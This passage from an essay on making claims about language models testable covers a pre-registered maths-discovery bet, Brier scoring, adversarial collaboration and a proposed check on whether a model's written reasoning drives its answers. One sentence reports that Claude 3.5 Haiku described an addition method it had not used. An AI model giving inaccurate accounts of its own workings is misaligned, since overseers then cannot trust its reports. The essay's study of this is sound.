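| System and tools | One named model, in the version on sale on 1 March 2027, with a limit of $1,000 and 72 hours per problem. It may run code and search published papers, but gets no other internet access and no human help | Disputes about harnesses, budgets and whose idea it was |
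| Tasks | 40 mathematical problems that their setters first solved after the model's training ended and have told nobody about. For 20 of them, the setters used only published methods. For the other 20, they used a step that two outside specialists cannot find in the literature | Leaked answers |
| Human baseline | Mathematicians who have not seen the solutions spend three days on each problem. The test is void if they find a new method for fewer than 5 of the second 20 problems | Blaming models for what people can't do either |
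| Threshold | The model finds a new method for at most one of those 20 problems. The test is also void if it solves fewer than 5 of the 20 that need only published methods | Arguing about what counts as a good score |
| Date | Testing ends on 31 December 2027, with a ruling by 30 June 2028 | Waiting forever for the next model |
| Probability | The critic gives the prediction an 85% chance of coming true, and a defender gives it 40% | Claiming afterwards to have been unsure |
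| Resolver | Three specialists, named in advance, who don't know which solutions came from the model | Letting either side judge its own case |
| Conclusion | If the prediction comes true, the defender stops saying that this model invents methods. If it fails, the critic gives up the known-ideas claim for models of this kind. If the test is void, both keep their views | Deciding what a pass means after seeing one |

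The 20 ordinary problems are a control. If the model failed on all the problems, the mathematics might have been too hard for it, and the test would show nothing about new methods. If it did well on the ordinary problems but failed on the others, where people sometimes succeeded, it would have the weakness that the known-ideas claim describes.

Strictly, the claim implies that the model will find no new methods. The threshold allows it one, because the specialists might miss an old paper that already contains the method. This makes the test only slightly easier for the critic. If people find new methods for a quarter of the problems, a model that did so equally often would score one or none only about 2% of the time (0.75²⁰ + 20 × 0.25 × 0.75¹⁹ ≈ 0.024).

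The specialists also have to read all the solutions in the same style and without names, because people's expectations of AI can affect results. Altmeyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did better at a task when they wrongly believed an AI was helping them, even if the researchers had described the AI negatively.

The test would be expensive, and finding 20 suitable problems might be the hardest part. The result would apply only to this model, in mathematics, at this budget. OpenAI spent far more than $1,000 on its Navier–Stokes proof, so a defender could reasonably predict that more money would change the outcome, but that separate prediction would need its own table.

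### Scoring a forecast

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring probability forecasts in 1950. The outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a forecast with probability p gets the score

(p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 1, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. In the example, the event is that the model finds at most one new method.

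| Forecaster | Probability | Score if the prediction comes true | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |
| Defender | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The rule rewards people for stating what they really believe. If a critic believes that the chance is q but announces p, the score that the critic should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on what the critic announces, so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. A critic who thinks 60% but announces 95% to sound confident should expect a score of about 0.36, compared with 0.24 for announcing 60%.

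Words like "never" and "any" commit a forecaster to something near 100%. If we treat LeCun's statement about the object on the table as a 99% forecast, he scored about 0.98, almost the worst possible. That is harsh for one podcast remark, and one score is weak evidence of anybody's judgment, because events with an 85% chance fail to happen about one time in seven. It takes perhaps dozens of forecasts on separate questions to show whether critics or defenders understand these systems better. The score also rates the forecaster rather than the claim, so a critic can score well for reasons unrelated to recombination, as Marcus might have done with his forecasts about prices.

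### Agreeing on the test with an opponent

A critic who writes a prediction alone may choose tasks that models are bad at for irrelevant reasons, and a defender may choose tasks that they are good at for irrelevant reasons. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents design the test together and agree, before running it, on what each side predicts. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea because he thought the usual exchange of critical papers and replies rarely changed anyone's mind.

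One of the largest examples concerns consciousness. Supporters of two rival theories agreed on experiments that recorded people's brain activity as they looked at pictures. A team that included neutral researchers registered the predictions before collecting the data. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the picture. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity towards the front when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared.

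The results, from 256 people, appeared in *Nature* in 2025 and challenged both theories. The researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation at the back of the brain, and mostly did not find the second burst at the front. Few supporters of either theory changed sides, and some disputed how much the failed predictions mattered. But they were arguing about specific predictions that their own side had approved, which has not happened in most disputes about language models.

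Those disputes have usually been debates. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) describes one between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on whether chatbots really understand. Bubeck was the lead author of a 2023 paper that claimed to see "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in GPT-4. A debate can clarify where two people disagree, but the audience can only judge their arguments. If Bender and Bubeck had collaborated instead, they could have chosen a task that he expected a model to do and she did not. If they found no such task, they would have learned that they disagree about what "understand" means and not about what models can do.

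Caplan and Barnett's bet has several features of such a collaboration, including a deadline and a way to appeal, but it includes no agreement about which claim about language models the result would support.

### Claims that models "understand" or "reason"

Defenders often escape these demands because their claims sound like plain descriptions. Bender and Inie quote a warning about this from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticized researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested they call such a part "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

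"Reasoning model" is a name of this kind. If we call o1 a G0034 model, we can still say that it writes a long text before it answers and that it did far better than earlier models on disguised planning problems. A defender who says that it also reasons should be able to say what else follows. It might follow that the written steps produce the answer. Researchers could test this by changing a number in the middle of the text, letting the model continue, and checking whether the final answer changes to match. The defender might predict with 80% confidence that the answer will change to match in at least nine cases out of ten, and agree to stop calling the text reasoning if it does in fewer than half. The prediction could fail, because the steps a model writes can differ from the ones it uses. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described a method of addition that it had not used.

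Claims that a language model understands something often rest on patterns researchers have found inside it. Altmeyer and colleagues show why such patterns aren't enough. They applied principal component analysis, a standard technique for summarising data, to the interest rates on US government bonds. The first two components closely tracked the average level of the rates and the gap between long-term and short-term rates, which economists use to judge the state of the economy. Nobody thinks the technique understands the economy, so a defender who counts a similar pattern in a language model as understanding has to name something further that the model can do and the technique can't, and then test it.

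Defenders have their own versions of the four responses. They blame the prompt, restrict the claim to the newest model, or define understanding as whatever produces good answers. Blaming the prompt is fair if they give the better prompt before the test and use it for every question. Restricting the claim to the newest model is fair if they say which model and by what date. They can also make Levesque and colleagues' weaker claim, that a model behaves in a way that would show thinking in a person. Anyone can test this by giving people and models the same tasks, without having to answer the no-meaning claim. But no result can count against the claim of a defender who meets every failure with a better prompt or next year's model, or that of a critic who says that output is irrelevant.
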